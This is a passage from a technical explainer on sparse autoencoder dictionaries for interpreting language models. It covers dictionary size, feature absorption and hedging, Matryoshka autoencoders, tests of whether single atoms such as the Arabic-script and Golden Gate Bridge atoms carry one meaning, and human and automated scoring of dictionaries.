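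They repeated this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had an atom depended strongly on how often its name appeared in the training text. The chance of having one reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live atoms. We should therefore expect a dictionary to need about a billion live atoms to represent a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

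The code may still represent a concept that has no atom of its own. For example, atoms for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The 60% figure is therefore the share of London boroughs with dedicated atoms, and it doesn't measure how much information about London the reconstruction preserves.

The same finding affects how much data a large dictionary needs. If each atom needs a fixed number of training examples of its concept, the data must grow in proportion to the number of atoms. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, but they note that the data cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of atoms indefinitely, because each atom would eventually receive almost no training examples.

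Gao and colleagues did not report a comparable coverage figure, but they found that single atoms for GPT-2 Small generally did better on 61 detection tasks as the dictionary grew. This is encouraging, but the tasks test for properties such as the language or sentiment of a text, which are much more common than the names of London boroughs.

### Absorption: when a specific atom silences a general one

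Some splits are harmless. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one atom responds to words starting with a lowercase "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and together they cover words starting with that letter.

Feature absorption is a more serious fault. An atom seems to represent a general concept but stays inactive on some examples of it, because a more specific atom represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues found this while looking for atoms that detect the first letter of a word.

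For example, suppose that "starts with S" has a direction s and the word "short" has a direction h at right angles to it. Every time "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true, so the activation vector is s + h. For other words starting with S, it is just s. With two atoms, there are at least two ways to reconstruct both kinds of input exactly:

| | Separate atoms | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of atom 1 | s | s |
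| Direction of atom 2 | h | s + h |
| Encoder weights of atom 1 | s | s − h |
| Encoder weights of atom 2 | h | h |
| Code for another S word | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

With absorption, the negative weight on h switches the first atom off for "short", and the second atom supplies both directions. The reconstruction is still perfect, but "short" now activates one atom instead of two. If 20% of inputs are other S words and 5% are "short", the average sum of strengths falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

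Training can reach this solution gradually. Chanin and colleagues prove that if the encoder subtracts a fraction δ of h and the second atom gains the same fraction of s, the reconstruction stays exact while the penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. Their calculation allows the second atom to grow longer than 1. If the penalty accounts for length, absorption still lowers the penalty for "short", but from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the k places for something else.

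Absorption depends on the hierarchy because, if h could occur without s, the second atom would wrongly add s to the reconstruction. In artificial data with four independent concepts, an autoencoder with four atoms recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the same autoencoder showed absorption, even though it had one atom for each concept.

In a dictionary with about 16,000 atoms, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one atom detects words starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81 but is inactive on "short". Another atom responds to variants of "short" and points slightly along the "starts with S" direction. Its component along this direction is only about a fifth of the main atom's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount.

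To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues prompted it for the word's first letter and switched off one atom at a time. Switching off the "short" atom had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they first removed the "starts with S" part of the atom's direction, which is strong evidence that the model used that part to identify the first letter.

Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general atom is completely inactive and a single other atom has a dominant effect. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then moved the first-letter information to another token.

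Absorption is worse than a missing atom for monitoring a model, because the general atom's strongest examples all look right and the inputs where it wrongly stays inactive are easy to overlook.

### Hedging: when an atom mixes related concepts

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more feature hedging, where the atom for one concept also contains part of a correlated concept that has no atom of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that training tends to cause this when there are too few atoms for both concepts.

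In the "short" example, suppose the dictionary has only one atom. If it points exactly along s, it misses h whenever "short" occurs, so the average squared error is 0.05. Tilting the atom about 13 degrees towards h lowers the error to 0.038, but the atom then represents "starts with S" with some "short" mixed in. Its component along h is about a quarter as large as its component along s, roughly the ratio the researchers found when they trained an autoencoder on data with these frequencies.

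A stronger L1 penalty does not help in this case, because the tilted atom is active on exactly the same inputs as it would be without the tilt. If the two concepts are positively correlated but can each occur alone, a strong enough penalty can prevent hedging. If they tend to exclude each other, the atom gains a negative component along the missing concept's direction, and a stronger penalty again does not help.

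| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts involved | Both have atoms | Only one has an atom |
| Relationship needed | One concept implies the other | Any correlation |
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Effect on the general atom | Its encoder excludes some examples | Its encoder and direction both change |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody knows the true directions. *Feature Hedging* therefore compares two copies of a trained dictionary. One copy gains 64 new atoms, and both then train on the same additional 250 million tokens. If an old atom contained part of a concept that now has its own atom, it should lose that part. The paper measures hedging as how far the old atoms of the two copies differ along the new atoms' directions, minus how far they differ along 64 random directions.

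On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 atoms. Hedging occurred in every dictionary but was much more severe in those with 4,096 atoms or fewer. In one case, a new atom responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old atom that lost most of the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute mainly used to link stylesheets. Hedging should affect related pairs like this, though this is only one example.

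### Matryoshka autoencoders

The usual way to get both general and specific atoms is to train several dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, instead put several sizes inside one dictionary, like Russian nesting dolls. With 32,768 atoms, for instance, one training step could work as follows:

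1. The encoder computes one code for the whole dictionary.
2. The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the first 128 atoms alone.
3. It does the same with the first 512, the first 2,048, the first 8,192 and finally all 32,768 atoms.
4. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

In symbols, where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m atoms,

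loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + any sparsity penalty or auxiliary loss

The first 128 atoms contribute to every reconstruction, so they need to be useful on many inputs, while the last 24,576 contribute only to the final reconstruction and can specialise.

The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first level contains only the "starts with S" atom. If that atom is active on "short", the first-level reconstruction misses only h, and its squared error is 1. If a later atom absorbs its role, the first level reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. Unless the sparsity penalty is very strong, this extra error is larger than the reduction in the penalty from absorption.

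Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found that, as expected, a standard autoencoder's general atoms switched off on artificial data when specific ones were active, while the Matryoshka autoencoder's did not. They also give an example of the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 atoms, one atom responds to female words and names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding atom no longer responds to "Lily", which has its own atom.

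On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka dictionaries had less absorption than other designs and were better at detecting concepts and at removing one concept without affecting others. Their results usually improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often got worse. However, Matryoshka dictionaries were slightly less accurate at reconstruction and took somewhat longer to train.

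They also bring back hedging, because the first level is a very small dictionary. In the same example, the first-level error is lowest when the "starts with S" atom tilts 13 degrees towards "short". *Feature Hedging* proposes weighting each level's error separately. Absorption subtracts specific concepts from a general atom's encoder weights and hedging adds them, so a suitable weighting can make the two effects roughly cancel.

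For five-level dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the best compromise was to give each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost level had about 0.32 of the outermost level's weight. Autoencoders trained with this weighting did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several benchmarks. However, the best weighting differed between two benchmarks that should measure the same ability, and no single set of weights can remove both faults for every concept.

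*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful atoms across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Is there a correct number?

Bricken and colleagues suggest that there may be an ideal set of atoms that a dictionary of unlimited size would find. These atoms would form groups with similar directions, and a small dictionary would give each group a single, less specific atom. If so, the correct number of atoms might not matter very much, because a dictionary that is too small would still provide a useful summary.

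The base64 atoms fit this picture because they split letters from digits, a distinction the model uses to predict the next token. Larger dictionaries also contain rarer atoms, as expected if smaller ones are incomplete. But hedging makes a small dictionary a less reliable summary than suggested, because one of its atoms can be a distorted version of a single concept instead of a clean average of several.

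There may also be no correct number of atoms. Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that some concepts form continuous families. For example, if a concept can point in any direction around a circle and only one atom may be active, 12 evenly spaced atoms leave a squared error of up to 6.7%. With 24 atoms, the maximum falls to 1.7%, and each further doubling divides it by about four. Adding atoms keeps reducing the error, so there is no point at which the number is correct.

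When a dictionary is doubled in size, only about a third of the atoms in the larger dictionary represent new concepts, according to research by Leask and colleagues cited by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

Reconstruction error cannot determine how many atoms to use. In the formula for GPT-4, the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, and Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active atom, by having an atom for every direction. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the structure of the model's activations.

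The evidence therefore does not rule out a finite set of true concepts, but nobody has found a dictionary size at which splitting stops. In practice, the number of atoms sets the level of detail, and the right level depends on the task.

### Choosing a size in practice

The frequency of the rarest concept of interest gives a starting point. If that concept appears once in 50,000 tokens, the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests about 50,000 live atoms, so a dictionary of 65,536 should be large enough if few atoms die. This is a rough guide, since the pattern comes from single-word concepts in one model, and that many live atoms give only about an even chance of finding one dedicated to the concept.

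More atoms can also make results worse. On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries of 65,000 atoms preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than dictionaries of 16,000 with the same L0. They suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause but did not test for either.

Training a second dictionary, about a quarter of the size, on the same activations is therefore worthwhile. If a general atom in the smaller dictionary activates on examples where its counterpart in the larger one does not, absorption is a likely cause. A Matryoshka autoencoder is a better choice when both general and specific concepts matter, while a standard one is enough when the main goal is accurate reconstruction. When a concept must not be missed, its atom also needs checking against labelled examples, including unusual ones, whatever the dictionary's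 size.

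## Testing whether one atom has one meaning

The label on an atom starts as a guess. Someone reads the texts on which the atom is most active, notices that they are all in Arabic script, and names the atom accordingly. Bricken and colleagues break such a guess into five claims, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. When the atom is active, the text is usually of the supposed kind (specificity).
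2. When text of that kind occurs, the atom is usually active (sensitivity).
3. Changing the atom's strength changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the label.
4. The atom does not simply copy a single neuron.
5. A dictionary trained on a second model contains a similar atom.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tested its claims on four atoms from its dictionary of 4,096, labelled Arabic script, DNA, base64 and Hebrew. The paper used these atoms because a program can recognise all four kinds of text from the characters alone, whereas an atom for, say, fantasy games would be much harder to check. The results therefore show that atoms with one clear meaning exist, but not how common they are.

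### Scoring text against a label

To check a label on 40 million tokens, Bricken and colleagues needed an automatic score for each piece of text. Their score, which they call a proxy, is

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

Here P(s | context) is the probability of the string s in the supposed context, and P(s) is its probability in the full training data. The score is positive if the string is more likely in that context than elsewhere. An atom's strength can depend on earlier tokens, so the proxy is the highest score among various strings that end at the current token.

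For Arabic, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string made entirely of Arabic characters scores about log(1/0.0013), or 6.6. If the string contains any other character, the proxy sets P(Arabic | s) to one ten-billionth instead of 1, and the score drops to about −16. The proxy also treats punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts, such as the full stop, as non-Arabic.

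Of the tokens on which the Arabic-script atom (A/1/3450) is active, 81% are in Arabic script, more than 600 times the share in the training data. That percentage rises from 25% where the atom is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5.

Weak activations are less specific to one concept for other atoms too. One possible reason is that the atom points slightly away from the ideal direction, so neighbouring concepts activate it a little. Bricken and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems for the Arabic atom, because most of its total activity comes from Arabic text. In a one-layer model, an atom's effect on the output is also roughly proportional to how strongly it activates. Their argument for deeper models is looser.

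Because strong and weak activations differ, an atom's top examples also make its meaning look more consistent than it is. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their top examples. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled from each of 11 equal bands between zero and the maximum activation when they judged atoms by hand.

The Arabic atom is less sensitive than it is specific. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of "al-", the Arabic definite article. Another atom, A/1/3134, was active on exactly those five. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 is active only on the second, while A/1/3399 is active on the first. When features split this way, the code may still contain information that one atom misses.

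Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the atom's strength and the proxy is 0.74. If both were yes-or-no signals, this correlation and a specificity of 81% would mean that the atom is active on about two thirds of Arabic tokens. The actual strengths vary, so this is only a rough guide to how many Arabic tokens the atom misses.

### Ablating and pinning an atom

An atom could follow a pattern in the text that the model never uses, so the third test looks at the model's output.

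Before a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In a one-layer model, multiplying an atom's direction by the weights that follow the MLP layer gives a logit weight for each token, which is a good approximation of how the atom changes that token's logit. Most of the Arabic atom's logit weights are close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens has much higher weights. These tokens are either Arabic characters or the beginnings of them.

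Logit weights can overstate what an atom does. The weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by typical strengths, or the atom may be active only where other parts of the model have already ruled out the tokens it favours. The calculation also simplifies a step that rescales the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked the effect directly by ablation, which removes the atom's contribution from the activation vector on every token of a text:

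x_new = x − f_i d_i

Removing an atom from the activation vector leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The model then finishes its calculation, and the change in the probability of each actual next token shows how much the atom helped or harmed that prediction. In the examples Bricken and colleagues show, removing the Arabic atom made the model worse at predicting Arabic script and improved its predictions only for punctuation that other scripts also use. The effects were larger where the atom had been more active.

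Pinning holds an atom at a high strength where it would normally be inactive. Bricken and colleagues gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and set the Arabic atom to the highest strength they had observed. The model then generated text that matched the atom's label.

Ablating an atom tests whether the model relies on it in ordinary text, while pinning it shows what the atom can do on its own. An atom could pass the pinning test even if ablating it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text, for instance because other atoms have the same effect.

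### Comparing the atom with neurons and with a second model

If a single neuron already responded to Arabic script, finding it would not require a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons with Arabic text among their top 20 examples and found only one. Of that neuron's 20 examples, one was in Arabic, 18 were in English, and one was in Cyrillic.

The atom's direction is also spread over many neurons. It has coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. Even so, one neuron could supply the signal while the others cancel its unwanted responses. To rule this out, Bricken and colleagues found the neuron whose activity correlates most with the atom's. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a very small part of its activity. Someone who studied only neurons would probably never notice that the model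 has a direction for Arabic script.

For the fifth test, Bricken and colleagues trained another one-layer model with a different random seed and learned a dictionary from its activations. The atom in the new dictionary that best matches the Arabic atom has a correlation of 0.91 with it across the same 40 million tokens. The new atom is slightly more specific than the original at low strengths.

Despite the close match, the two atoms' logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23, because most of the vocabulary has small weights that look like noise and differ between the models. Arabic tokens have high weights in both. In a more extreme case, two atoms respond to an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their activity has a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both atoms serve to predict the full stop after the abbreviation, and their effects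 on other tokens hardly matter.

Bricken and colleagues made a better comparison by multiplying an atom's strength at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. This score counts only the effects that matter in real text. Atoms with similar activity in the two models generally had similar scores too.

The two models share an architecture and a training set. A twin is therefore good evidence that an atom is not an accident of one training run, but the atom could still reflect a pattern in the data rather than something particular to how the model works.

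### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

| Atom | Correlation with its proxy | Most correlated neuron | Correlation with its twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Responds to several non-English languages | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | DNA is a tiny part of its activity | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | Also responds to code, HTML and web addresses | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | The same neuron as for Arabic | 0.92 |

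All four atoms do well on the neuron and second-model tests, but their correlations with the proxies vary widely. A low correlation can come from a problem with the atom or with the proxy, and the only way to find out which is to read the cases where the two differ.

The DNA proxy models a sequence as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G. It needs at least two tokens, because a single token such as "CAT" could be an ordinary word. When Bricken and colleagues read examples where the atom and the proxy disagreed, the atom was right in all but two. For instance, the proxy rejects a real sequence if a space separates two groups of letters. The atom is also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the letters, and ablating it there makes the model worse at predicting them. The atom's main weakness is that it can be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence.

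The base64 proxy has the opposite fault, because it also gives high scores to strings that aren't base64. It compares a string's probability in random base64, where each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64, with its probability in the training data, estimated from how common its tokens are. Suppose that a hexadecimal string, which uses only digits and the letters A to F, consists of four one-character tokens, each of which makes up one in 1,000 tokens in the training data. The string's estimated probability is one in a trillion in the training data but about one in 17 million in random base64, which is about 60,000 times higher, so it scores as base64.

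A different atom, A/1/3817, responds to hexadecimal text, so the base64 atom is inactive there even though the proxy score is high. Bricken and colleagues think the correlation is only 0.38 mainly because the proxy is too broad. The atom is also narrower than its name suggests, because it responds mainly to letters. A proxy for that narrower label should give a higher correlation.

The Hebrew atom resembles the Arabic one. Its lower score may be partly due to another atom, which is active on the first half of split Hebrew characters and predicts the second half. Some of its apparent false positives are spaces and punctuation, which the proxy does not count as Hebrew.

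### An apostrophe atom and a chain of atoms

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on the residual stream of a model with several layers. To find an atom for apostrophes, they gave the model a text ending in "Dave'" and ranked the atoms by their strength on the final apostrophe. The strongest atom mainly read from one unusual dimension of the residual stream, and the second was for apostrophes in names such as O'Brien. They studied the third, number 556.

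This atom activates mostly on apostrophes, especially when it activates strongly, and its weaker activations include other punctuation. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated it, the logit for "s" fell most, as expected if the atom helps predict the "s" in "let's" or a possessive. The atom is inactive on many other apostrophes. Separate atoms respond to those in words like "I'll" and "don't", so "apostrophe before s" is a better label than "apostrophe".

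For comparison, they looked for the single dimension of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes. Many of its strongest activations were on apostrophes, but few of its moderate and weak ones were. Someone who read only the top examples could easily have given it the same label as the atom.

They also asked what makes an atom active in the first place. Their example is an atom in the last layer that responds to text inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis. They traced its causes in four steps:

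1. Find the atom's maximum strength M over the dataset.
2. Sample 20 texts on which its strength is between M/2 and M.
3. Ablate each atom in the previous layer's dictionary in turn, run the model again, and record how far the target atom's strength falls.
4. Keep the atoms with the largest effects and, if desired, repeat the procedure for each of them one layer earlier.

The result is a tree of atoms leading to the closing parenthesis. Cunningham and colleagues expected earlier layers to detect the kinds of text that come before a closing parenthesis, such as dates and acronyms. Many atoms in neighbouring layers had similar meanings and directions, which suggests that parts of the tree carry one concept from layer to layer. An attempt to find the links from the model's weights, without running it on text, produced no meaningful connections.

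The tree comes from strong activations only, so it may leave out what causes the weak ones. Ablating one atom at a time can also miss redundant causes. If either of two earlier atoms is enough to activate the target, removing just one changes little.

### The Golden Gate Bridge atom

In a large model, the most interesting atoms have meanings that can't be defined by a list of characters. Templeton and colleagues studied an atom in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They set out to establish two of the five claims for it, specificity and an effect on the model's behaviour that fits the atom's meaning.

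Instead of using a proxy, *Scaling Monosemanticity* had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label fitted the text at about 1,000 of the Golden Gate Bridge atom's activations. The scale ran from 0, for an irrelevant label, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the text. The label fitted all the texts with strong activations very well. Weaker activations included text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments.

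Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for these weaker activations. An atom's strength might represent the model's confidence, or separate central examples from related ones. The dictionary might be imperfect, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without increasing reconstruction error much.

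The atom is not tied to particular English words. It had the highest average strength of any atom on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in each of several other languages tested, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary's training data contained only text.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested the Golden Gate Bridge atom's effect on behaviour by holding it at ten times its maximum strength, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction is linked to the concept in the model's output as well as its input. But the atom never reaches such a strength in normal use, so the experiment is weaker evidence about its ordinary role than an ablation would be.

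Templeton and colleagues narrowed down the label of an atom for errors in code by testing it on constructed inputs. The atom was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python, so it could have been an atom for Python, for spelling mistakes or for bugs. It was also active on similar mistakes in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It responded to division by zero too, which involves no misspelling. Raising its strength on correct code made Claude invent an error message, and pushing it far below zero on faulty code made Claude give the output the corrected code would have produced.

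Templeton and colleagues also compared a random sample of atoms from their smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the atoms, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The lack of a matching neuron is therefore typical of that dictionary, not just of hand-picked atoms.

### How often atoms miss the concept in their label

Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure, because it requires a fair sample of all the text that fits a label. In a July 2024 follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four labels. Too few passages were about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that atom. The other three atoms, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were inactive throughout most of the passages that clearly fitted their labels.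 For example, the brain sciences atom did not respond to a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing back through a scar.

Other atoms responded to more of these passages, but often because they were less specific. The atom active on the most brain science passages seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects. The researchers also found atoms that filled some of the gaps, such as one that is active very close to the word "brain". They could not account for every clear example of a concept this way, and they left open whether the dictionary lacked some of the concepts Claude represents.

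A low score of this kind can mean that the atom is unreliable or that its label is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by not using a label. They give a language model 15 short texts that activate an atom and ask it for ten similar ones. The atom's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

The test used atoms from a dictionary of about a million atoms for Gemma 2 2B and checked whether each was active on new texts that closely imitated its own examples. Of the 1,347 atoms with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. These 82 atoms were therefore unreliable despite their high scores.

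Poor imitations by the language model explain few of the failures. In a blinded check, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate an atom with that atom's real examples. They could not distinguish 79% of the failed texts from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the atom.

The 6% probably understates the problem because Tian and colleagues excluded atoms with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and atoms that often became inactive when they shortened the examples. This removed about four fifths of the atoms in that dictionary, including the rare ones and those that depend on a longer context. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, even in Matryoshka ones.

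These findings are consistent with the much worse results for the three atoms in Claude. An atom that responds to one kind of neuroscience text would score well on imitations of that text and badly on the full range of text that someone might call brain science. Many misses probably occur because the label is too broad, and a narrower label would remove them.

Feature absorption is harder to fix with a better label, because the exceptions follow no rule that a person would guess. Chanin and colleagues found that in dictionaries with a low L0, the atom for a first letter was rarely active on words starting with other letters but missed many of its own. In dictionaries with a high L0, it missed fewer of its own words but was active on more of the others. The average performance of these atoms never matched that of a simple classifier trained on labelled words.

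Combining one concept with another can also switch off atoms for the first, even when the first still applies, as "shovel" does to a yellow shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this with 200 nouns in sentences of the form "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each and comparing the atoms active on the noun with and without them. The changes in active atoms were out of proportion to how little the meaning had changed for a person. In artificial data with known concepts, by contrast, a large enough dictionary kept the original atoms active and added new ones.

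Some of the lost atoms may have responded to a noun directly after "a" rather than to the noun's meaning, in which case they should have switched off. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against any particular label than against the general idea that a code lists the concepts present. It is still a good reason to test an atom on phrases as well as single words.

### Why one atom may not be enough

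Geometry also limits what one atom can represent. An atom with a ReLU encoder is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activation vectors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one such atom can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's examples from everything else. If the examples form a cluster with other concepts on all sides, any flat boundary either excludes some of them or includes examples of other concepts.

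The boundaries of several atoms can together enclose a cluster that no single boundary could isolate, if a concept counts as present only when all the atoms are active. This rule makes the combination more specific, but it can't fill gaps where an atom misses the concept, because each added atom is another condition the text must meet. Filling gaps requires counting the concept as present when any one of the atoms is active. For Arabic script, that would mean using A/1/3450 together with A/1/3134 and A/1/3399. However, each atom added this way brings its own false alarms.

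Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between finding the best atom for a concept and finding the best concept for an atom. The two searches can give different results. In their illustration, three units respond to tigers, but one also responds to cars. A search for tigers would find this unit, but someone who started from the unit would not label it "tiger". An atom that does well in a search for a concept therefore still needs a separate test of specificity.

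They also argue that whether an atom has one meaning depends partly on the vocabulary available to describe it, since texts can share something that people have no word for. This is a reasonable caution against rejecting an atom too quickly. The base64 atom for encoded readable text, for example, seemed at first to follow no rule. But an unnamed pattern should still predict new cases, so whoever proposes one can test it on text they didn't use to find it.

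## Scoring a whole dictionary

A dictionary can contain an excellent atom for Arabic script even when most of its other atoms are uninterpretable. Judging the whole dictionary requires estimating how interpretable a typical atom is, how much of the layer's function the atoms reproduce together, and how precisely someone can use them to change the model's behaviour.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to score a dictionary with a single measure, the total information needed to describe the autoencoder and the data, on the idea that less is better. But this total did not track how interpretable the atoms seemed to them, and dictionaries with hundreds of active atoms per token could score better than much sparser ones.

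### Human ratings

The measure that Bricken and colleagues trust most is human judgement. One of the authors rated atoms from the dictionary of 4,096 and neurons from the same layer, without knowing which was which. The rater proposed an interpretation based on the texts and on the output tokens that the atom or neuron made more likely, and then gave points:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |
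| Do the tokens with strong activations fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| Do the favoured output tokens fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some output tokens do not fit, do their effects differ clearly in size from those that do? | 0 or 1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum score is 14 because the point for a clear difference in size is available only when some output tokens do not fit, and any such tokens already lower the score by a point.

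The rater scored each band of activation strength separately, for a total of 412 bands from 162 atoms and neurons. The median score was 12 for atoms and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means the rater could not form any hypothesis, and the team considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable.

A slight bias could hardly produce such a large gap. But the only rater had a stake in the result, and may sometimes have guessed which were atoms and which were neurons, because atoms are active much more rarely. The ratings also leave out 460 atoms (11% of the dictionary) that were dead or almost never active.

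### Automated scores

Rating thousands of atoms by hand takes too long, so both teams of 2023 adapted a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. Cunningham and colleagues scored each atom in four steps:

1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the atom's strength on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest strengths, show five of them to GPT-4 with the strengths marked, and ask it to describe what activates the atom.
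3. Give only the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the atom's strength on every token of ten other fragments, five with high strengths and five random.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. This is the atom's automated interpretability score.

The first five atoms in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The atom described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored lowest, and one for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. A low score can mean that the atom has no clear meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-3.5 made poor use of a good description.

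The choice of test fragments also affects the score. Scores fell when Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, which seldom contain a rare atom's strong activations. Bricken and colleagues had the same problem when they weighted their examples by how common each kind is in real text. Nearly all the weight then went to text on which the atom was inactive, so predictions of zero almost everywhere could score well, and a few false positives lowered the score sharply.

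Their main version therefore gives no such weights. Claude 2 received 49 examples from the full range of activation strengths, wrote a description, and used it to predict activity on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Twenty of these contained the tokens that activate the atom most strongly, but in other contexts, so a description such as "the word *the*" would fail for an atom that responds to "the" only in mathematics. Claude's predictions were much more accurate for atoms than for neurons.

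Bricken and colleagues then tested the same descriptions on the model's output. For each atom, Claude received 50 random tokens and 50 from those whose probability the atom raises most, and used the description to judge which could plausibly come next. It was right 74% of the time for atoms and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence than the prediction of activity, on which atoms from a model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than those from the real model. There is no reason to expect an atom that only reflects patterns in the text to do well on output tokens. However, the test is easiest to apply to a one-layer model, where an atom affects the output almost directly.

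### Comparing atoms with other directions

Neurons are a weak standard of comparison, since other methods can also find directions in the space of activation vectors. Cunningham and colleagues compared their atoms with four alternatives in the residual stream:

- **Its own axes**, which take the place of neurons here.
- **Random directions.**
- **Principal component analysis (PCA)**, which finds the directions along which the data vary most.
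- **Independent component analysis (ICA)**, which looks for directions along which the data differ most from a bell curve. Sparse concepts should produce such directions, because they are usually absent and occasionally strong.

With 150 directions per method, the atoms had much higher average scores than the alternatives in the early layers of the six-layer Pythia-70M. ICA was the best alternative, and the axes did no better than random directions. The atoms' advantage shrank with depth, and by layer 4 (counting from 0) they were about level with ICA. In the last layer, they were barely better than the alternatives.

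The comparison with principal components may be unfair, because an atom is active only above a threshold, while a principal component is active on half of all possible vectors. To check this, Cunningham and colleagues let only the strongest few components be active on each token, matching the average number of active atoms. This restriction removed only a small part of the difference. The comparison with ICA is less even, because ICA trains slowly and they trained it on only about 4 million activation vectors.

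The fading could mean that sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers. It could also come from the scoring method, because GPT-4 did not see what the atoms predict, and atoms near the output may be easier to explain that way. The last-layer atom for closing parentheses is an example, but one atom is not enough to show which explanation matters more.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, later confirmed the general result on a larger model. Atoms from Google's published dictionaries had clearly higher automated scores than neurons, principal components or the axes of the residual stream.

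A high average score does not show that a dictionary is complete. Cunningham and colleagues obtained similar scores for dictionaries of different sizes, including some with fewer atoms than the activations have dimensions, but the smaller ones reconstructed the activations less accurately.

### How much of the layer the atoms reproduce

The simplest measure of completeness is explained variance, which compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average vector x̄:

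explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance explained means little without the average L0, the mean number of features active per token. PCA with all its components explains 100% of the variance, but nearly every component is active on every token.

Explained variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, even though some matter much more to the model than others. Loss recovered measures their effect on its predictions:

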